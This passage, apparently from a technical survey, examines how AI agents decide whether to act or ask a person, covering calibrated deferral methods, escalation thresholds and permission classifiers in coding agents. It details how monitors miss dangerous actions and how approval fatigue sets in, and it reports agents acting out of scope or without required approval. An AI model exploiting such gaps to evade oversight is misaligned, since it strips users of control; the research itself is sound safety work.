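A robot that asks often may still ask about the wrong things. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) gave the language model a library of worked examples. For each of 400 practice tasks, a person marked the correct options and the model wrote an explanation of why they were correct. When a new instruction arrives, the model looks up the three most similar examples and reasons through the options in the same way. Conformal calibration then builds the prediction set, as in KnowNo. In a "direct" version,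 the model lists the valid options without calibration.

The next table compares the methods on 200 household tasks, using GPT-4 Turbo and a target of 85% for the calibrated methods.

| | KnowNo | Introspective, calibrated | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended option in the set | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asked a question | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Asked when the instruction was clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
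| Wrong when acting without a question | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |

Judging from the percentages, 78 of the 200 instructions were clear. KnowNo asked for help on about 40 of them and the calibrated introspective version on about 5. On the 122 ambiguous instructions, the number of questions rose slightly, from about 115 to 121. The robot asked fewer questions overall because it asked far fewer needless ones. The questions also improved. The share of prediction sets with an option that didn't fit the request, such as an apple when the person wanted a soda, fell from 51.0% to 27.5%.

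The direct version performed best in the test, but its error rate has no guaranteed bound. A developer has to choose between it and a method whose error rate is bounded on similar tasks.

*CoFineLLM* by Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) changes the language model itself. Normal training rewards a model for giving the correct action a high probability. The researchers added a penalty for unnecessary questions:

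training loss = prediction loss + λ × max(p − δ, 0)

Here p is the probability of the most probable wrong action, δ is the conformal cut-off and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty applies (approximately) only when the correct action is already in the prediction set. With a cut-off of 0.20, a correct action at 0.60 and a wrong one at 0.30, the robot would ask a question, and the penalty is 0.10 × λ. If the correct action has a probability of only 0.10, there is almost no penalty, and training concentrates on getting the answer right first.

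They tested this with a small model, Gemma 3 1B, that moved keys, balls and boxes around a simulated grid. Before training, it needed help at every step. With a 95% target, ordinary training reduced this to 12.7% of steps, and adding the penalty reduced it to 9.7%. With an 85% target, the penalty lowered the rate from 3.7% to 1.0%, and from 11.7% to 6.0% in unfamiliar settings with cars and fire hydrants. Most of the reduction therefore came from making the model better at its task.

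These robots were more uncertain about instructions than about norms. They had to work out which drawer someone meant or how many blocks "a few" are. Some cases involved safety, such as a plastic tray in a hot oven, and the food sorting depended on one person's tastes, but no third party's wishes counted. The person who gave the instruction also knew the answer, and KnowNo's guarantee holds only if that person answers faithfully. If the calibration labels record what users wanted, the guarantee does not cover whether a colleague would mind.

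The penalty in CoFineLLM could do harm on contested norms. If the labels record majority verdicts, the penalty would train a norm model to rule out the minority's verdict so that the agent can act without asking a person.

### Keeping to a person's budget

KnowNo's user chooses a success rate and accepts however many questions it takes. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a robot learns by imitating a person who operates it by remote control, and it sometimes hands control back to that person. Instead of a success rate, the person chooses the maximum share of time steps at which the robot may request help.

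The robot asks for help when a situation seems novel or risky. It measures novelty with an ensemble of control programs trained on different samples of the demonstrations. If their proposed movements vary a lot, the situation is probably unfamiliar. It measures risk as 1 minus the estimated probability that it will reach its goal, with later success counting for less. Risk matters because a familiar situation can still require precision, as when the robot moves a spoon close to someone's mouth.

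The robot sets each threshold from its own history. With a budget of 1% and 10,000 past situations, the risk threshold is the level that only 100 of them exceeded, and the novelty threshold works the same way. This is the budget rule from the theory of deferral, with a cut-off taken from earlier days. However, the robot asks when a situation exceeds either threshold, so if the 100 riskiest and the 100 most novel situations don't overlap, 2% of situations qualify, twice the stated budget. Long interventions partly offset this, since the robot takes back control only when its risk is below the median and its proposed movements are close to the person's.

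When the robot could ask for help while working, it succeeded in every trial of a simulated peg-insertion task and a physical cable-routing task. Hoque and colleagues also had ten people supervise three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. The robots performed 80% better than with the next best method, and the people did 58% better on their own task. Ten people is a small sample, but the study measured how much the interruptions disrupted their other task, an effect that most researchers studying deferral assume without measuring.

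The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the method works only as well as its estimates of novelty and risk. The novelty estimate carries over to norms more easily than the risk estimate, which covers only the risk of failing at the task. Opening a colleague's mailbox may well be the surest way to find the invoice, so an office assistant would need a separate estimate of whether people would object. That estimate would be harder to train, because an assistant often can't tell whether it has offended someone, whereas a robot can check whether the peg is in the hole.

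Later methods set the threshold differently. *ASkDAgger* adjusts it to reach a chosen target, such as a minimum success rate. It also shows the teacher what the robot plans to do and uses the teacher's reaction as training data. *When and What to Teach* (2026), on agents that use websites, estimates from past outcomes whether the teacher can solve the current failure. This fits the theoretical point that asking is worthwhile only if the person is likely to do better than the agent.

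The most recent successor, *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026), uses a general reward model to estimate the robot's progress from 0 to 1 as it works. The robot asks for help when this estimate drops sharply over a short period, for instance because the robot has dropped something, or stalls over a longer one. On each of four simulated tasks, the best setting had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed attempts in which the robot asked and the share of successful attempts in which it didn't. The best settings of ThriftyDAgger and four other methods scored lower on all four tasks. The rule also doesn't need recalibrating when the robot's control program changes. But it triggers a request only after progress has dropped or stalled, which is soon enough when a robot drops a block but too late when an agent has already read a private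 email.

### How readily language models ask

When its designer sets no deferral threshold, a language model still has to decide whether to act or ask, and its choices show the threshold it effectively uses. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight models using recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests had kept their bookings, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether crowdworkers had called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer had preferred.

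Each prompt also included a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate the decision to a human. The researchers fitted a line to each model's escalation rates and defined its implicit threshold as the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time.

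| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

Under the cost-based rule, a threshold of 53% is right if an error is about twice as bad as asking a question, and a threshold of 91% is right if an error is about 11 times as bad. A threshold above 100% is never justified, however much worse an error is than a question, because the model would then usually escalate even when it was certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get a far less cautious assistant without changing any instructions.

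The researchers then removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. This method assumes that removing a hint affects escalation only through the model's confidence, but a model might also escalate less because the prompt no longer mentions accuracy.

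Next, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to correct the thresholds. They told two models that acting on a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the best threshold, and let them reason longer before answering. The table shows how often each model made the better choice between acting and escalating.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
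| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone helped Qwen much. When it only reasoned more, its predictions improved but it also escalated less, so it chose no better between acting and escalating.

Fine-tuning Qwen on worked examples gave the best results. The examples showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The fine-tuned model chose correctly almost 100% of the time, even on the film data, which it hadn't trained on. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84%, because it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

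Even 84% overstates what the model could do without a hint. A model that always uses an accuracy of 80% in its calculation will always act when an error is twice as bad as a question and always escalate when an error is 50 times as bad. Both policies are mostly right and require no knowledge of the case. When an error was four times as bad, where the true accuracy matters, the model scored only 48% to 68%. Fine-tuning had taught it to do the calculation, but not to estimate its own accuracy. A norm-guided agent would have to get that estimate from a calibrated norm model.

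### Do moral dilemmas cause doubt, or just escalation?

The same study's one test on moral questions uses answers from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. Six of the models predicted a person's choice and could then escalate. Content filters blocked the dilemmas for the two GPT models.

| Model | Escalated with hint | Escalated without hint | Accuracy with hint | Accuracy without hint |
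|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.3% | 70.6% | 61.2% | 52.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.0% | 94.6% | 65.8% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.4% | 91.3% | 70.4% | 69.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.5% | 93.5% | 65.1% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.7% | 99.9% | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 98.2% | 100.0% | 70.2% | 68.4% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret these rates as appropriate doubt about questions with no objectively correct answer. The accuracy figures partly support this. A model that is right 61% to 70% of the time should always escalate if making an error is at least four times as bad as asking a question, and a wrong choice about who dies is surely worse than that.

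But the models might also escalate because the topic is moral, however uncertain they are about the particular case. The best evidence for this is Qwen3.5-9B, which seldom escalated elsewhere. On the main tasks it escalated about half the time when its accuracy was 56%, and less often when its accuracy was higher. Here it escalated 68% of the time, even though its predictions were 61% accurate. Mixtral's accuracy fell by 26 points without the hint, but its escalation rate also fell slightly, when greater uncertainty should have raised it. This comparison is weaker because Mixtral was already escalating almost everything, and its uncertainty may not have increased as its accuracy fell.

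The high stakes could also explain part of the extra caution, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the topic. A better test would add moral questions on which almost everyone agrees, such as whether to brake for a pedestrian. A model that escalated those as often as the dilemmas would be reacting to the topic. Until someone runs such a test, the topic explanation seems at least as likely as the researchers' own. If it is right, that would be a problem for an office assistant, which might ask about anything phrased as an ethical question but open the mailbox without asking if the task was described as a file search.

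### Acting, asking or refusing

The agents described so far either act or ask. Asking is a poor safeguard when the user wants something harmful, because the user will just say yes. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, therefore trained a guard model that checks each of an agent's actions and either allows it, asks the user, or refuses it.

The researchers had agents carry out tasks on nine real office applications, including team chat, file sharing and health records, all filled with invented data. They added cases from five public benchmarks. This gave 9,203 actions, plus a set from the email application kept for a separate test. Two language models labelled each action using a list of 14 patterns. "Ask" covers actions with a missing detail, an unclear target or doubtful authorisation, and single actions with serious, irreversible effects. "Refuse" covers actions such as leaking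 data, stealing credentials and harassing a named person. The researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set, reporting 92% human agreement with its labels.

The guard gives each response a probability. If "refuse" has the highest, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

q = P(act) / (P(act) + P(ask))

and lets the action go ahead if q is at least a threshold τ. Suppose it gives opening the mailbox 0.55 for acting, 0.35 for asking and 0.10 for refusing. Then q = 0.55/0.90 = 0.61. With τ = 0.68, the value used in the main test, it asks the user. A developer can change τ without retraining the guard. The value that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager but only 0.38 for a ticketing system.

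| | Overall accuracy | Asked when it should act | Acted when it should ask | Harmful actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% | 61.0% |

The comparison favours Safety Sentry, a small model with 4 billion parameters, because it was trained on thousands of cases labelled in the same way as the test, while the other models had only a prompt. Its accuracy fell to 85.4% on the email application, which was not in its training data; Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.8% there. Safety Sentry also asked more unnecessary questions than Claude on that application (16.5% of the time against 11.5%), although it skipped fewer necessary ones. Part of its lead on the main test therefore probably comes from learning the labellers' conventions.

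Chen and colleagues also tested whether a guard adapts to the user. They paired actions with short notes about the user's wishes that changed the correct response. For example, one user might want to confirm every deletion, while another might have approved routine ones in advance. Adding the notes reduced Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy from 72.5% to 56.5%, but Safety Sentry's only from 88.4% to 87.0%. In a separate test with contradictory or outdated notes, Safety Sentry scored 81%.

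The notes work like local rules, which often settle norm questions better than general opinion does. But they record only what the user wants. Most of the 14 patterns concern authorisation and damage, and none covers an action the user may authorise but a colleague would resent. A developer could add a pattern for intrusions on third parties and have the guard ask the colleague instead of the user.

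### The same dilemma in different words

An agent's decision to act or wait should depend on the situation and not on how someone phrases it. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested this in nine models with three dilemmas. In the first, an agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that starts an intervention, but its instructions require a manager's approval first. In the second, an agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, an agent decides whether to answer a question about a company's data policy or only link to the policy.

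The researchers wrote each dilemma in five wordings with the same facts and at five levels of severity. The leak, for example, ranged from a contained spill to one that would poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. Each model faced each of the 25 combinations 100 times. Further versions removed the dilemma, for instance by having the manager approve the intervention. They didn't treat either choice in the original dilemmas as correct, but scored four properties:

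- stability: rewording doesn't change the choice
- monotonicity: rising severity moves the choice in one direction only
- decisiveness: the model makes the same choice nearly every time
- Pareto viability: the model takes the option that everyone involved prefers and has permitted, when there is one

Decisiveness is 1 minus four times the average of p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs in which the model takes the action. A model that intervenes half the time scores 0, one that does so 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that always waits for approval scores 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four properties, so a zero on any property makes the overall score zero. The table shows five of the nine models, including those with the highest and lowest averages.

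| Model | Chemical leak | Data policy | Upgrade | Average | Largest shift from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 points |

A shift of 99 points means that, at the same severity, the model almost always acted with one wording and almost never with another. The last column shows each model's largest shift, so typical shifts are smaller, but the largest was more than 50 points for eight of the nine models. Severity had a more orderly effect, with monotonicity of at least 0.9 in 22 of the 27 model-dilemma pairs.

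A high score doesn't show that an agent asks at the right times. Some models did well on the leak scenario by consistently doing what the engineer asked without the required approval, however small the spill, and by holding back in the versions where immediate intervention was unnecessary. Libert and colleagues correctly count this as coherent, but the manager might have preferred to be asked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was perfectly decisive about the data policy because it always disclosed the details. In some runs it disclosed them even after the legal team had reported errors in the documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

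Three scripted dilemmas are too few to rank models reliably, but the effect of wording is large enough to matter when setting a deferral threshold. A threshold that works for one phrasing of a request may fail for another. A separate norm model can be just as sensitive to wording, so the agent should act without asking only if several descriptions of the action all fall on the safe side of the threshold.

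## Observations of permission classifiers in coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Since August 2026, new sessions on most plans start in auto mode, where a permission classifier reviews actions in the user's place. A permission classifier is a language model that judges whether a user has authorised an action. It is a norm model for one norm, that an agent should do only what its user allows. The situation it judges is the conversation so far.

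This norm is much narrower than everyday etiquette. One person's wishes usually settle the question, and that person is often there to ask, so disagreement among people seldom matters. The remaining doubt comes from the model's limits and missing information. Anthropic's default rules protect some third parties, for example by stopping the agent from changing shared resources it didn't create. But the user can lift some of these blocks by approving the action, without anyone consulting the colleagues who share the resource.

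### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the design of Claude Code's permission classifier. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, run without review. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the commands the agent has issued, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

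The classifier works in two stages. The first is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word answer. If it flags the action, the second stage rereads the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code resumes asking the user to approve actions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, auto mode turns back on when the user approves the action they are asked about.

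False positives alone would almost never trigger this return to the human. At Anthropic's measured false positive rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 reviewed harmless actions to reach 20 needless blocks. If such errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be about 1 in 16 million. Control therefore returns to the user mainly when blocks have a common cause. The agent may keep trying something it shouldn't, or the classifier may lack information about the company's systems, which Anthropic gives as the usual reason.

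The rule responds to repeated conflict between the agent and the classifier, not to uncertainty. Neither stage outputs a probability, and unlike the three-way guard Safety Sentry, the classifier has no "ask" verdict. Disagreement between the stages partly indicates uncertainty, because an action that the first stage flags and the second clears is probably a borderline case. But auto mode allows these actions without asking the user or telling them that there was any doubt.

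### What the second look gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Each of the 52 had been rejected by an employee at the time or flagged in a later review.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false positives. It also cleared five or six of the 52 dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. (Since 6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number, that figure is presumably an average over several runs.)

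An agent with a deferral threshold could instead ask the user whenever the two stages disagree. If 1 in 1,000 reviewed actions were dangerous, the stages would disagree about roughly 8,100 harmless actions and 10 dangerous ones in every 100,000. The user would have to answer about 780 questions for each dangerous action, and would still have to recognize the dangerous one. Auto mode doesn't ask those questions, and it lets the 10 dangerous actions through.

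Fifty-two cases are too few for a precise estimate. If the classifier missed 9 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for the true miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. This interval doesn't account for how the cases were selected. The test set could not include dangerous actions that neither an employee nor a later review noticed, and those may well be harder for a classifier to catch too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger, such as an irreversible deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the version history. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as permission for the next. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions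 but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Asking the user can settle such a case, because the user knows what "clean up" was supposed to include, which a model can only guess from rereading the words. Under the current rules, a general go-ahead doesn't lift a block. The user has to name the action and what makes it dangerous, and the approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing approval.

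### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct comparison with human approval. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

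Testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only 6 that they rejected.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, 943 dangerous commands (89.6%) would have been stopped, 0.6 percentage points more than with the classifier alone. If an average session contained 40 prompts (an invented figure), the testers would have answered about 7,000 prompts for each additional dangerous command they stopped.

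The testers and the classifier also tended to fail on the same commands, as members of an ensemble often do. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but would have caught about 16 if the errors had been independent. A developer who adds human approval as a second check therefore can't assume that people will catch the commands that the classifier misses.

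People rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rejection rate stayed the same. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to prompts after approving many harmless ones. Some of the drop could also be because testers who were careless from the start approved commands quickly, got through more prompts and so made up more of the late group.

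The study doesn't report a false positive rate, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% figure from March suggests that auto mode is far from blocking everything, but that figure comes from different traffic and an earlier version.

### Whether developers would do better on their own code

The 13.6% figure may understate the share of dangerous commands that developers catch in their own projects. The testers worked on unfamiliar code in a test environment where they couldn't damage a real project, and they probably wanted to finish. A developer working on their own project knows which folder holds the only copy of important data and has a reason to protect it.

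People did much better in a smaller experiment with everyday actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions involving payments, messages, files and the like, and 7 went beyond what the user had requested. People who were asked to approve each action separately blocked about 60% of those 7, slightly more than the 54% that an automatic review blocked.

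Several differences could explain the gap between 60% and 13.6%. Yan's participants faced 18 prompts rather than dozens. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had reason to expect more of them. They had also just judged examples of similar actions, and most people can judge a payment more easily than a shell command. Because the two studies differ in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

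Reducing the number of questions didn't improve the answers in Yan's experiment. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of consequence. This reduced the prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but the group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they mostly said yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's explicit approval.

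Professional developers also review some things less carefully than others. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Respondents who knew of security or privacy problems did so more often than the others. The survey can't establish whether heavy use led to both lax approval and more experience of problems.

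Reviewers seem to check AI agents' code less thoroughly as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. With experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Approval rates for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so general leniency doesn't explain the rise. Part of it could still be justified trust, if reviewers had learned that an agent's work was usually sound.

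### Single prompts, plans and flagged sessions

Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before it changes anything. Anthropic takes the low figure as a sign that many people click through prompts without reading them. The 3% rate alone doesn't establish this, since most commands are harmless and users who read every prompt carefully could reject just as few.

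Plan rejections are also an indirect measure of care, because a plan covers many decisions, any one of which the user may want to change, and sending it back is an ordinary way to improve it. Still, the 39% shows that people often give a plan a substantive answer. Users are the authority on what they want done, which is what a plan is about, but approving a single command often requires a technical judgment that they are less able or less willing to make.

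Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

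This comparison wasn't randomised. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have worked on different projects. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and monitoring may flag the two modes at different rates. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 6 of which involved serious harm, and monitoring flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. Serious harm would then appear in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions, even though it was equally common in both modes. The result is consistent with the tester study but adds little to it.

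### Requests that leave the scope open

Most of the commands in the tester study should have looked dangerous to anyone who read them. The classifier did far worse on actions that are dangerous only because the user didn't mean them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete old branches of a code project, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. One request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held similar jobs the user hadn't meant. An answer key listed which items each request covered.

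The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 160 went to the classifier, and the other 93 were types that auto mode allows without review.

| | Unauthorised actions let through | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Among the actions it reviewed, the classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so a block on these requests was no evidence that an action lacked authorisation. Higher stakes mainly made the system more restrictive. When a request concerned live systems instead of test systems, it blocked 34.8% of authorised actions, up from 9.2%, but still let through 74.7% of unauthorised ones, down from 88.1%. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation in such cases instead of refusing.

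The 81% and the 17% from March are compatible because they come from different kinds of cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. The stress test covers only one model and four artificial settings. Another model, Claude Opus, judged the actions against the answer key, and a human checker agreed with 44 of 50 judgments.

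*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) found that such results do not mean that language models are poor at reasoning about permission. It uses 50 scenarios in which the action stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. For instance, a refund is allowed while an employee holds delegated authority to issue it and forbidden after somebody withdraws that authority. Each scenario has two permitted and two forbidden versions, so a guardrail that always gives the same verdict gets half of them wrong.

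Two of the eight guardrails judged all 160 test cases correctly. Others did badly. One that screens for harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, because actions such as issuing a refund contain no offensive content. So a capable model can apply permission rules if it is given the rules and the evidence.

Jing and colleagues also found that many blocks came from failed reviews rather than from judgments about the action. When they asked a small model for a detailed written review, it returned no usable decision in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases. Each failure blocked the action, so counting only blocks would have made the model look cautious. An agent that defers after several blocks should count these failures separately, because they contain no information about the action.

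Requiring two models to approve each request can block many permitted ones. On 1,215 further requests from formal access policies, the best single model approved 1 forbidden request and denied 10 permitted ones. Giving a second model a veto, which applies the worst-case rule to an ensemble of two, prevented the one wrong approval but blocked 171 permitted requests.

### What happens when the user states the scope

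The requests largely explain why these results differ from the stress test's. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the ambiguous requests in November on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope, and the classifiers let through 54% to 93% of them. But 132 of these actions broke rules that were in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files for certain tickets, but the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files.

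A classifier can't detect a violation of a rule that nobody has stated. At best it can detect that the request doesn't specify whether an action is allowed, which is a reason to ask. Yang and colleagues supplied the missing rules by adding a statement of scope to each request, such as one that limited deletions to files in the test area that belonged to a particular person and project. They then reran the classifiers on the same recorded actions.

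| Product | Out-of-scope actions let through: original request | With scope stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell together, whereas moving a threshold only trades one for the other.

Stronger classifier models didn't have this effect. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 with a stronger model, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to do the second-stage review, and the product blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, Claude Code's false positives rose from 23 to 134.

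More facts about the situation helped the classifiers only when the scope of permitted actions was stated. Yang and colleagues tested ten model settings with the original requests, and the classifiers missed 58% of out-of-scope actions. The rate was 59% when the classifiers also received the output of earlier commands and details such as who owned each file. Without a stated scope, a classifier has no basis for judging whether a file's ownership matters. With the scope stated, the classifiers missed 9% of out-of-scope actions without these facts and 1% with them.

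Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 new runs with the rules included, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action, so the classifiers had none to catch. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

These are best-case figures, because Yang and colleagues took the statements from the answer key. A real user might forget a rule or state it wrongly, and nobody has measured how well the classifiers cope with that. Some errors also remained when the statements were complete. In one run, Codex's classifier approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A similar trade-off would be a mistake for the mailbox, because the fact that opening it damages no data doesn't make up for the owner's missing consent.

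### Which questions to put to a person

The testers overlooked plainly dangerous commands, while the classifier usually recognised danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A sensible design would use the classifier for routine danger checks and ask the user about intent. Users know what they meant, but a person who approves nearly everything misses too many dangerous commands to justify the interruption.

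Eight statements of scope were enough for all 128 of Yang and colleagues' tasks, in which the agents proposed 360 actions. One question at the start ("only your own files, or everybody's?") could therefore replace dozens of prompts about single commands. Real work is less repetitive than a benchmark, so one question would replace fewer prompts there. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the scope is unclear but didn't measure how often an agent would have to ask. Auto mode currently encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

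Users may also resist deciding in advance. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, perhaps because a category such as "delete something" was too broad to judge without a specific case. A question about the current task is more concrete than a standing rule and, like a plan, covers more than a single command. Asking about the task is probably best, though no study has directly compared asking about rules, tasks and single commands.

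When an agent has to ask about a single action, the prompt should describe the action's effect, because approval from someone who can't tell what they are approving adds no information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched approval to automatic, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31 cases the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

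Developers report being more careful with some requests than with others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected ones. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and the tester study suggests that people scrutinize a dangerous request less than they think when it arrives among fifty routine ones. An agent that asks rarely, and mostly about surprising or irreversible steps, gives people a chance to check each request carefully.

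Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since users may simply be fatigued. An agent that learned its norms from such approvals would become more permissive each time a user approved a prompt without reading it. It would still appear very well calibrated, because the labels used to measure its calibration would come from the same inattentive approvals.

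For the office assistant, a question about scope would be whether to search only the user's mail or other people's as well. The user's answer would show what they allow, but not whether the colleague minds.
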